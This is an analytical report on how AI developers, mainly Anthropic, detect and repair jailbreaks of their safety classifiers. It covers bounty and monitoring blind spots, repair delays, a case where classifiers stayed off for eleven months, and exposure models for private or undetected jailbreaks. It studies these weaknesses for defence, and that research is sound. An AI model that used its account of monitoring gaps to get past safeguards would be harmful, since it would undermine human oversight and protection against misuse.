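| Channel | Whom it reaches | Whom or what it misses |
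|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | Skilled people who want payment or recognition | Malicious users, and jailbreaks outside the programme's terms |
| Threat intelligence | People who post or sell jailbreaks | People who share them with nobody, or only in closed groups |
| Customer reports | Businesses that can see what their own users ask | Users who got what they wanted and have no reason to complain |
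| Published research | Academics and other companies | Techniques nobody publishes, and any use before publication |
| The developer's own monitoring | Everyone whose conversations the developer can check | Jailbreaks that look like ordinary use |

The terms of a bounty determine which jailbreaks people look for. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists payments of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants, who had to be invited, had little financial reason to report a jailbreak that worked on only one question. In May 2025, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, if the jailbreaks gave access to information about biological threats (Anthropic, 2025).

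Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a similar reporting programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both came after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Threat intelligence covers people who would never report jailbreaks to the developer. Anthropic hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and these firms also look for leaked access keys, especially those of customers who are exempt from the classifiers.

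Public claims of jailbreaks can also be false alarms. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Before training on a reported attack, a developer therefore has to reproduce it and check that the answers are harmful.

### Jailbreaks that attackers keep private

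These outside channels won't reveal a jailbreak that its owner keeps secret, and if the developer's own monitoring also misses it, it can keep working indefinitely. Anthropic thinks a malicious user is unlikely to benefit from such a jailbreak for long. The user would have to find it well before the bounty hunters, testers and hobbyists who are also looking. If they bought it instead, the seller would have to keep it from everyone who might claim the bounty, and the purchase could expose the buyer.

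This argument assumes that somebody well-meaning will soon find the same jailbreak. In a public challenge run by Anthropic, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. If universal jailbreaks are that hard to find, the few well-meaning people who succeed may find different ones from those that malicious users find. Fewer malicious users will find one too, but those who do may be able to use it for longer.

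The argument also depends on the size of the bounty, since a seller could turn it down if a criminal group offered more. Anthropic says it will watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

Developers also have to avoid treating a jailbreak as less urgent just because it is hard to find. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking gives full marks for "discoverability" to a technique that is already public, and none to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted person has reported in confidence. This makes sense for deciding which known jailbreaks to fix first, because public ones spread quickly. But outsiders are unlikely to report a technique that takes months to find, so a malicious user who already has it could go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic can raise a rating if the scale's formula understates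 the danger.

### Conversations the developer cannot check

Monitoring works only on conversations the developer can read. Anthropic says that privacy and data retention rules limit its offline monitoring. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, for example, it can't search older ones for a newly discovered jailbreak. If a customer's contract forbids storage, the developer can only monitor conversations as they happen. Keeping conversations longer would help with detection, but it would expose more private conversations to reviewers and to anyone who stole the data.

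Records can also be missing by mistake. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that switched off the blocking classifiers also switched off logging of flagged traffic. The Next Web reports that this lasted eleven months and affected roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic could search the conversations later only because the raw transcripts still existed. On the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this through an outside tip.

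Cloud companies also offer Anthropic's models to their own customers. Anthropic says it has offline monitoring in all of these environments, with some technical differences. The developer of an open-weight model can't see conversations on other people's computers, so it can learn about attacks on those copies only from what people publish or report.

### Missing measurements

No developer appears to have published what share of successful jailbreaks its offline monitor detects in live use, or how long after a jailbreak's first use the monitor usually detects it. Anthropic gives neither figure in its public account of its safeguards, and Ming and colleagues give neither for Sangfor's.

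Laboratory studies have measured detection delay in prompts rather than hours. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested whether a detector would raise an alarm when attacks from a new source began to appear in a stream of prompts, using eleven sources that were not in its training data. The detector rarely flagged sources that differed little from known ones, and when it did, it was often because of an early chance alarm. As a result, the measured delays were shorter for the sources it was worst at detecting. A developer's average detection delay could also be misleadingly short, because it leaves out every jailbreak the developer never found.

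Developers can partly solve this by running the monitor on attacks they already know about. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the systems that bounty participants attack and check how many successful participants the classifiers identified. Such tests are small because few participants succeed. If a monitor caught all 10 jailbreaks in a test of 10 independent ones, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The results may also be too optimistic, because bounty participants intend to report their jailbreaks and have little reason to hide from the monitor.

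## What developers have promised and how repairs went

Detecting a jailbreak protects people only if the developer repairs the safeguard in time. In May 2025, Anthropic published a requirement to repair jailbreaks promptly, along with test results suggesting that it could. Nine months later, it admitted that repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic.

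### The 2025 requirement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the version in force in May 2025, a model needed the stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed them.

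Anthropic's safeguards had to meet seven criteria, one of which was "rapid remediation". According to its safeguards report, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy listed fast patching, contacting the police and keeping logs as examples.

The requirement doesn't set a number of days, because how fast a repair must be depends on how quickly an attacker could do harm. If building a weapon takes months of help from the model, as Anthropic assumes, a two-week repair could be fast enough, but even two days could be too long if an afternoon of help is enough. The standard is sensible, but it is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic keeps its threat models secret.

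The closest Anthropic came to setting a deadline was for changes that could seriously weaken its overall safety argument, such as universal jailbreaks becoming widely available. If Anthropic learned of such a change, a designated officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Possible actions included filters based on regular expressions, classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and larger, more expensive classifiers, but Anthropic gave these as examples and did not commit to any of them.

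In its report on activating the new safeguards, Anthropic names proliferation as one of its repair techniques and says the research by Peng and colleagues is an important part of why it believes rapid repair is feasible. The weaknesses of their benchmark, such as its use of altered attacks chosen in advance, therefore also weaken the case that Anthropic could keep its promise, though Anthropic had also run its own test.

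### Anthropic's test of rapid response

The test used about 16,000 prompts from sessions in which Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack their prototype. Anthropic split the prompts by date into an earlier and a later half. It generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and measured how many attacks in the later half succeeded. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If every prompt in the later half counted as an attempt, successes would have fallen from roughly 880 to 42.

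This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to break a real safeguard. However, they were attacking the old classifiers, not the updated one. Many of them probably also contributed to the first half and kept using the same techniques. The result therefore shows that an update can block the next attacks of a similar kind, but not how well it works once attackers adapt to it. Anthropic also had thousands of prompts to learn from, far more than a developer has on the day someone reports a new jailbreak.

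The update also made the classifier block more harmless questions. Its false positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Some of the fall in attack success may therefore come from blocking more biology of every kind. Anthropic thinks adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would probably solve this, but it doesn't report trying it. It also doesn't say how the update affected refusals in ordinary traffic.

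Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deployment could add days. Training and evaluation together take less than three hours, or about 1% of a ten-day repair, so faster training would hardly shorten a slow repair. Sangfor's 16 hours aren't directly comparable because they include the time its security team spent confirming the threat.

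Anthropic also tested the classifiers it was preparing for release against attacks from an earlier bug bounty, each of which had obtained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The previous system, which participants in Sharma and colleagues' study had failed to break, blocked 93.1% of these attacks. The release candidate blocked 98.3%, so about a quarter as many got through. This is evidence that the new version kept its defences against known attacks, but the test doesn't measure how long it would take someone to find a new one.

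### Updating a classifier and changing the model

A developer that claims to have fixed a jailbreak may have changed any of several things. The table combines a non-binding plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 with the time ranges in its 2025 safeguards report.

| Repair | What changes | Time stated |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safety instructions | The prompt given to the main model | Used when a patch isn't ready |
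| Classifier adjustment | The classifier, but not the overall system | Often 1 to 10 days |
| New defence or architecture | How the safeguards work | Weeks to months |
| Further safety training | The main model itself | |

The first option resembles the defensive suffixes that Peng and colleagues tested, which did better than fine-tuning when the developer had no variants yet. The second is what Peng and colleagues call rapid response. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier is an example of a new architecture.

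Updating a classifier doesn't change the main model, so a jailbreak can still work for anyone who reaches the model without going through the classifier. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that one large life sciences company can exempt up to 10,000 users, and that a few hundred other people have exemptions. Users of Anthropic's product for classified American government networks can also use it without the classifiers. Anthropic vets organisations before exempting them, and the government product requires a security clearance, but updating the classifiers doesn't protect against misuse of these accounts.

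Retraining the main model would make it more likely to refuse wherever it runs. It could also change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the developer would have to test much more than the jailbreak. A classifier is easier to replace because it performs only one task.

### Deciding which jailbreak to repair first

Anthropic says that four factors determine how it responds and how soon:

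- whether the jailbreak is publicly known
- how many questions it works on, and how much of the model's ability it preserves
- the resources each possible repair would need
- the effect on legitimate users

The first two concern the danger, and the last two concern the burden of the repair. Anthropic doesn't say how it weighs them against each other. A public jailbreak that works on nearly every question should clearly come first, but the priority of a powerful jailbreak that only one trusted tester knows about is less obvious.

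The second factor matters because a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still produce poor answers. In Anthropic's public challenge, graders counted the specific technical details in each answer. Based on Anthropic's average scores for the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks contained about 4.8 details per question, compared with about 7.0 for an unprotected model. But participants moved on once they had a passing score, so they might have obtained more details by continuing. On one question, the jailbreaks scored slightly higher than the unprotected model.

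Anthropic measured usefulness more directly in a small trial. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another also had an unprotected model, and a third had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better.

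With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The jailbreak group also had technical problems at first, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak seriously degraded the model's abilities and warns against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same. Still, a developer with evidence like this can reasonably fix a more useful jailbreak first.

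However, attackers may be able to improve a weak jailbreak. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, built an automated system that repeatedly refines attacks, and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A developer that postpones a repair because the jailbroken model gives poor answers gives attackers time to improve the jailbreak in this way, so it should also consider how easy that would be.

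Developers and governments also lack a common way of describing how serious a jailbreak is. There was no agreed standard, for example, for settling the dispute over the claimed Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic proposed its draft severity scale partly for this reason, and has asked universities, industry, civil society and governments to criticize it. A shared scale could also affect repair times, because a developer that rates the severity of its own jailbreaks in effect sets its own deadlines, and outsiders could use the scale to question those ratings.

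### How the repairs went

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. It added that if such jailbreaks were much more common, it would very likely notice and could consider more burdensome repairs.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced the new classifiers. The firms it pays to search private forums and black markets hadn't found any either, though Anthropic concedes that they may have failed to get into the right places. This result was better than Anthropic had predicted and suggests that the classifiers were hard to break. But it isn't evidence of how quickly Anthropic can repair a public jailbreak, because Anthropic had none to repair.

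Anthropic had to repair jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers had reported privately. By the time of the Risk Report, it had repaired all but the most recent one, which it was still working on. It says the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". This admission is more credible than a claim of success would be, because it doesn't flatter the company.

It is also vague, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were, how long each repair took or what caused the delays. The report's section on rapid response repeats the four factors but leaves out the earlier ranges of 1 to 10 days and weeks to months. Anthropic said in 2025 that the bounty would provide data for evaluating how quickly it could patch jailbreaks, so it may well have the figures.

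The delays may have innocent explanations. Bounty participants sign a confidentiality agreement, so their jailbreaks rank low on the first of the four factors, and Anthropic may have chosen to deal with them more slowly. Some jailbreaks may have needed a new architecture instead of a classifier adjustment. Anthropic also generally runs a separate bounty to check that a significant change to its classifiers is robust before deploying it, which gives better evidence that a repair works but delays its deployment.

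The delays matter more if several jailbreaks use the same weakness. Anthropic says that many of the jailbreaks it knows about do, and that repairing them may therefore block others it doesn't know about. Until the repair is deployed, anyone who has found one of those other jailbreaks can keep using it.

In the same report, Anthropic says it has given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. In May 2025 it presented this monitoring as a way to identify jailbreaks in use. Meanwhile, it has raised its largest bounty from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 people take part in an average month. The change makes Anthropic depend more on people who choose to report what they find.

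### The policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). It also introduced nonbinding public goals and Risk Reports every three to six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says that the company will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. These include bounties, attack tests, threat intelligence and classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The summary of these plans sets a minimum for how hard the safeguards should be to break but not for how quickly Anthropic should repair them, so repairs could become slower without breaching that minimum.

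The recommendations for the industry still include the idea of prompt repair. Under them, a developer should restrict what its models do, quickly detect and act on misuse, or do both. It should also make a strong case that attackers can't reliably and sustainably get around these measures with jailbreaks. The word "sustainably" allows for rapid response, since a jailbreak that stops working after three days doesn't give an attacker sustained access. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

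In February, Anthropic promised to discuss repair times again in its next Risk Report, which it published on 14 August 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier ones. He was struck by how much better AISI seemed to be at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and he doubts that AISI is anywhere near the limit of what attackers could find.

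If he is right, a quiet period in the bounty programme is weak evidence that the classifiers are secure. Anthropic wants its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined by the time AI can automate much of AI research. In that case, this goal also looks modest, because the testers could meet it and still miss jailbreaks that AISI finds.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers could examine repair records that Anthropic removes from the public version. thezvi writes that the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

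### When the classifier isn't running

The longest failure on record didn't involve a jailbreak. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would consider an outage of its output classifiers that led the model to answer harmful questions somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such outages to be rare.

But The Next Web reports that the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. They had already been off for about nine months when Anthropic repeated in February 2026 that it expected such periods to be rare. The company was regularly sending identical test prompts to its own service and to its models on Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere, but those tests evidently didn't reveal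 the problem. According to thezvi, the contractors' traffic carried a label marking it as internal use.

Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but the failure is relevant to rapid response because retraining the classifiers would not have fixed it. Anthropic could build a new classifier in 40 minutes, but it took eleven months to restore the classifiers on these platforms. A developer that measures repair time only from when it learns of a problem would leave out most of that period.

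### The public record of repairs

The table lists the repairs described above. Empty cells are unknown.

| Problem | Safeguard first failed | Found | Repaired | Independent retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from tests before Claude Opus 4's release | | By May 2025 | | |
| Jailbreaks from the bounty and outside testers, except the latest | | May 2025 to February 2026 | By February 2026 | |
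| The latest of these jailbreaks | | By February 2026 | | |
| Universal jailbreaks found by AISI and CAISI | | | | |
| Missing classifiers on contractor platforms | May 2025 | By April 2026 | April 2026 | |

For the first row, Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had effective repairs available, which doesn't show when it deployed them. For the fourth, it says the testers' work led to targeted improvements in its filters, and that it was using the automatically refined jailbreak to improve its safeguards. An outsider can calculate how long the safeguard failed only in the contractor case, because no other case has both a start and an end date.

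Anthropic's reports on criminal misuse have similar gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and said it had used each one to strengthen its safeguards. Disrupting an operation can mean banning its accounts, which may take effect at once, so a disruption doesn't show that Anthropic had already changed a classifier to stop other people from doing the same thing.

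There is also little evidence about how quickly other companies repair jailbreaks. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies now use classifiers against biological weapons. Companies with similar frameworks may still repair jailbreaks at different speeds. OpenAI has said that it can change a written policy faster than it can retrain a classifier, but it didn't say how long either takes.

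Self-reported cases are hard to compare even when they include dates. One developer might measure repair time from when a tester submits a report, and another from when its staff have reproduced the attack. One might call a jailbreak repaired when the original prompt fails, and another only when most variants fail too. Developers also choose which cases to describe, so an average of published cases could look good because the worst failures were left out.

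An independent retest would answer some of these questions if the testers did more than repeat the original attack. Suppose they need 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and the developer then updates its classifier. If that jailbreak now fails but they find another in 11 hours, the update has achieved little, whereas it has helped a lot if the next one takes 60 hours. The testers will know the system better the second time, so the comparison may understate the improvement. They would also have to check how many harmless questions on the same subjects the new version blocks.

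## How much harm can occur before a repair

Even with few published repair dates, a simple model can show which delays matter most. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented except where a source is named.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose new jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate r, and each works for a time T before an update blocks it. T is the exposure window. It starts when somebody first uses the jailbreak, so it includes the time before the developer notices. On average, r × T jailbreaks are open at once, and the chance that at least one is open on a given day is

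1 − exp(−rT)

where exp(−rT) is the chance that none is. With one new jailbreak every 30 days, the model gives these results:

| Exposure window | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03 | 3% |
| 7 days | 0.23 | 21% |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 63% |

The formula can also give the highest rate at which new jailbreaks could appear while keeping the share of days with one available below a given limit. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. The upper end of Anthropic's range for a classifier adjustment is 10 days. If each jailbreak stayed open that long, a new one could appear at most about once every 95 days to stay at 10%, or once every 45 days to stay at 20%. If each stayed open for 30 days, the limits would be about once every 285 days and once every 134 days.

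### When some jailbreaks are never detected

Now suppose the developer never detects 10% of jailbreaks, and these keep working. The detected ones still close after time T, but the missed ones accumulate. If m is the share missed and t is the time since the service began, the average number open is

r × [(1 − m) × T + m × t]

After a year of twelve 30-day months, 1.2 missed jailbreaks are open on average. If the other jailbreaks each stay open for 7 days, they add another 0.21 on average, and the chance that at least one jailbreak is open is about 76%. Repairing them in one day lowers that chance only to about 71%, and repairing them instantly would still leave it at 70%.

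| Share never detected | Chance after a year, 7-day window | Chance after a year, 1-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 56% | 47% |
| 10% | 76% | 71% |

A developer that misses 10% of jailbreaks and takes a week to repair the rest would therefore gain far more from halving the share it misses than from repairing seven times as fast. If it misses only 1%, though, the faster repairs cut the chance by about half. Speed also matters more early on, because with 10% missed and a week per repair, the missed jailbreaks take about nine weeks to outnumber the detected ones that are still open. In that case, cutting the repair time from seven days to one lowers the chance after the first month from 27% to 12%.

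### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that jailbreaks arrive independently. But they may come in bursts because a new release attracts attackers, as in the disputed Fable 5 case that SecurityWeek reported. If jailbreaks arrived in pairs on the same day, at the same overall rate and with a 7-day window, at least one would be open on 11% of days instead of 21%. However, the repair team would have to fix two jailbreaks at once, which could lengthen the window.

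The model also assumes that attacks don't overlap, so a repair for one never blocks another. If unrelated updates happened to block each missed jailbreak after 90 days, the chance in the 10% case with 7-day repairs would fall from 76% to 40%. Broad updates are therefore more valuable than narrow ones, since they may block attacks the developer has never seen.

The third assumption, that every jailbreak is equally useful, conflicts with Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. Each of the upper levels is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so the danger can rise even when the number of open jailbreaks falls.

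Windows also vary in length, and a few slow repairs can dominate the average. If nine repairs in ten take 3 days and the tenth takes 90, the average window is almost 12 days. At an average of one new jailbreak a month, the chance that at least one is open at any given time is then 32%, compared with about 10% if every repair took 3 days. Anthropic's scale lets the company raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

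Nobody knows r either. In June 2026, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch had produced no universal jailbreak. Suppose the total was 3,000 hours. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none. After launch, the public could easily spend 1,000 hours a day trying, though most of them would be less skilled than the testers. The test results are encouraging, but they don't rule out frequent jailbreaks once many more people are looking.

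### The argument that delay is tolerable

An unpatched jailbreak causes harm only once somebody uses it for something harmful, which takes time. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considers how a company could manage such misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models. Rapid response is one way, and how well it works depends on what attackers can achieve before the repair.

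One premise of rapid response is that a single failure does relatively little harm, which is Peng and colleagues' low-stakes condition. They also ask whether people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous. If people do, the developer may get an early warning. But a monitor that detects only weapons-related content would miss these trial runs.

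In its 2025 threat model, Anthropic expects that a person without expertise who wanted to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. Its safeguards therefore focus on blocking help with extended, end-to-end work. Anthropic says they aren't meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep people from getting commonly available single facts.

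Sending dozens of queries takes less than an hour, so the argument that the work would take weeks has to depend on later questions building on earlier results. Someone whose experiment fails in the fifth week needs advice about that failure, and they can't get it from the model if the repair came in the second week.

A user who needs many queries also gives the developer more chances to notice. If each query had an independent 5% chance of exposing the user, they would be exposed 92% of the time over 50 queries and 14% of the time over three. In practice, the queries aren't independent, since a jailbreak that fools a monitor once will often fool it again.

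Interrupting an attacker's access can also delay a project without stopping it. Suppose a project needs 60 days of access and the attacker can use every jailbreak as soon as it appears. If a working jailbreak is available on 21% of days, the project would take about 290 days instead of 60. Some people would give up, but a patient attacker who keeps notes between periods of access could still finish.

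### Getting a plan in one session

An attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out over the following months without the model, in which case a repair after a week would come too late. Anthropic raised this possibility in 2025 and said it couldn't confidently judge how likely this was. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought someone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice.

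Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats both the assumption and the uncertainty, and describes a relevant trial. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. So two days of access can improve a plan a great deal, and many repairs take longer than that.

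But every participant's plan contained critical failures. Somebody following one of these plans would probably need more help, which supports Anthropic's assumption. The evidence is dated, though, because Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covers. A later model might produce a plan with fewer mistakes, and an attacker might take the remaining questions to an open-weight model that no developer can patch.

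Anthropic argues that its safeguards would still reduce the risk if short sessions turned out to be enough, though it is less confident about the protection in this case. The classifiers also block brief requests for dangerous help, and many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, as in the smaller planning trial described earlier. The protection would come from the classifiers' original strength and the worse answers, not from quick repair.

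### Private jailbreaks

The sustained-access assumption is not reassuring when an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and the developer's monitoring misses it. The attacker can then have months of access, even if the developer repairs known jailbreaks within a day, unless one of those repairs happens to block the private jailbreak too.

The effort of finding a jailbreak may not deter a serious attacker. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four participants who got the model to answer all eight questions took an estimated average of 50 hours each, and none took less than 33. A three-month project at 40 hours a week takes about 500 hours, so spending 50 more on a jailbreak would add only a tenth to the work.

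Skill and feedback are bigger obstacles. Few participants got that far, and those who did had an automatic grader that scored each answer. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback. A real attacker without expertise has no such grader and may not notice that a jailbroken answer is wrong. Anthropic's view that a private universal jailbreak is an unlikely route to a weapon is therefore plausible, but it depends on how many capable people are trying, and nobody outside the company can check that number.

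### Harm from a single answer

The low-stakes condition fails when one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic gives the example of a model that reveals a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. Under its severity scale, such an output can receive a higher rating even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Updating the classifier stops the next person from getting the same answer, but the first attacker already has it. A developer that notices the conversation could still limit the harm by warning the software's maker.

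The danger of an answer can change quickly. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same answer today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw. For harms of this kind, the developer has to prevent the first success or help others fix the software before attackers exploit it.

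### Agents that finish long tasks in hours

Anthropic's estimate of weeks or months partly reflects how slowly people work. An AI agent can plan a task, ask itself follow-up questions and correct its own mistakes without waiting for a person. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. If an agent can finish in an afternoon what used to take a hacker two weeks of conversations, a repair that takes several days comes too late to interrupt the work.

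The problem is most serious for hacking and other work done entirely on computers. Agents don't make cells grow faster or deliver laboratory supplies, so biological projects still involve long waits. The sustained-access assumption is therefore strongest for the biological threats Anthropic designed it for. A developer would need separate evidence to justify the same repair deadline for hacking.

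### Turning attacker effort into a risk estimate

A developer can try to replace these general arguments with a calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In the first, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause serious harm. In the second, the developer argues that the safeguards around a capable model are good enough. Repair time matters only for the second kind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of this kind for a hypothetical developer.

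The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm, and paid testers try to get useful answers to them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against time spent. Banning testers would slow the experiment, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account.

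The next step turns effort into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), the share of novices who give up after each length of time (f), and the chance of success after time t (p). The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times. The developer calculates the risk when people can use the protected model and when they have no AI model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

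Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(n) to get n requests past the safeguards, then

p_protected(n/Q + E(n)) = p_unprotected(n/Q)

With safeguards, a novice who continues reaches the same chance of success later. Suppose a novice who makes one request a day has a 1% chance of success on reaching 60 requests, with no chance before then and no further chance afterwards. If the safeguards add a 90-day delay, the novice reaches that point on day 150 instead of day 60. Of 20 people who try each year, perhaps eight would continue for 60 days but only two for 150, so expected successes fall from 0.08 to 0.02 a year. If 0.01 would have happened without AI, the model's contribution falls from 0.07 to 0.01. The safeguards reduce risk here only because the delay makes people give up, so they don't protect against the two who continue.

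### How response time enters the safety case

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its models every 24 hours on jailbreaks detected by its classifiers, reported to its bounty program or posted online. When simulating this in testing, the developer also patches after a tester gets three requests answered, if that happens within the 24 hours. Otherwise, a tester with one good jailbreak could get every request answered in a day, which would make daily patching look useless.

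The limit of three answers a day comes from an expert judgement that novices wouldn't benefit from more. This is the sustained-access assumption again, and it strongly affects the result. An attacker who saves 50 answers for later, or an agent that can use 50 in an hour, would get much more out of a one-day window than the test allows.

The developer also promises to bring the risk down within a month if an evaluation predicts that it will exceed the agreed limit. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. Novices start their projects at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak removes all protection. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected model. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit.

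If the month begins when the developer identifies the danger, the developer has about two of the three months to identify it. The argument fails if a jailbreak stays hidden for longer, even if the developer then keeps its promise. The three-month figure also depends on the simulation's settings, especially how long projects take. The simulation also keeps the number of attempts fixed, although a widely publicised jailbreak might encourage more people to try.

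If no repair works in time, the developer can restrict access. Anthropic did this quickly in June 2026, though for a legal reason. The US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and because the company had no reliable way to check nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A suspension stops further use of even an unpatched jailbreak, but all legitimate users lose the service too.

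The calculation covers only slow threats. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000, and assume that nobody succeeds sooner. They leave faster threats as an open question, since the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. They also call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model.

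Anthropic took a different view in 2025. It said that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route, and it judged its safeguards mainly by qualitative standards. Its caution about the final number is reasonable, because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist. But even without trusting that number, a developer can use the simulation to see when a one-month response becomes too slow, by shortening the projects from months to weeks or letting the jailbreak go unnoticed for longer.

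## What the history of antivirus software shows and does not show

For decades, antivirus companies have repaired their defences after attacks. Their record is some evidence of how rapid response could work over many years, a longer period than any jailbreak study has covered.

### Signature updating

Each step in the way traditional antivirus software handles a new threat has a counterpart in rapid response. The software relies on signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious programs. When an antivirus company obtains a sample of a new malicious program, its analysts look for a pattern that harmless programs don't contain, such as a particular sequence of bytes. They check the pattern against harmless files, and the company sends it to every customer's machine, where the software blocks any file that matches.

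| Antivirus software | Rapid response |
|---|---|
| The company obtains a malicious program | The developer detects a jailbreak |
| Analysts widen the pattern to cover related programs | A language model writes variants of the jailbreak |
| Analysts add the signature to the list | The developer retrains the classifier |
| The company tests the signature on harmless files | The developer tests the classifier on harmless prompts |
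| Customers' machines download the signature | The developer redeploys the classifier |

Proliferation most resembles writing a generic signature, which covers a family of programs. For example, a single signature from the antivirus company Symantec for attacks on a flaw in Microsoft Paint matched 127 different malicious files. But an analyst works out what the family has in common before writing a generic signature, whereas in proliferation the developer supplies more examples and leaves the classifier to find the common features. The developer therefore has to test the classifier to learn what it will block.

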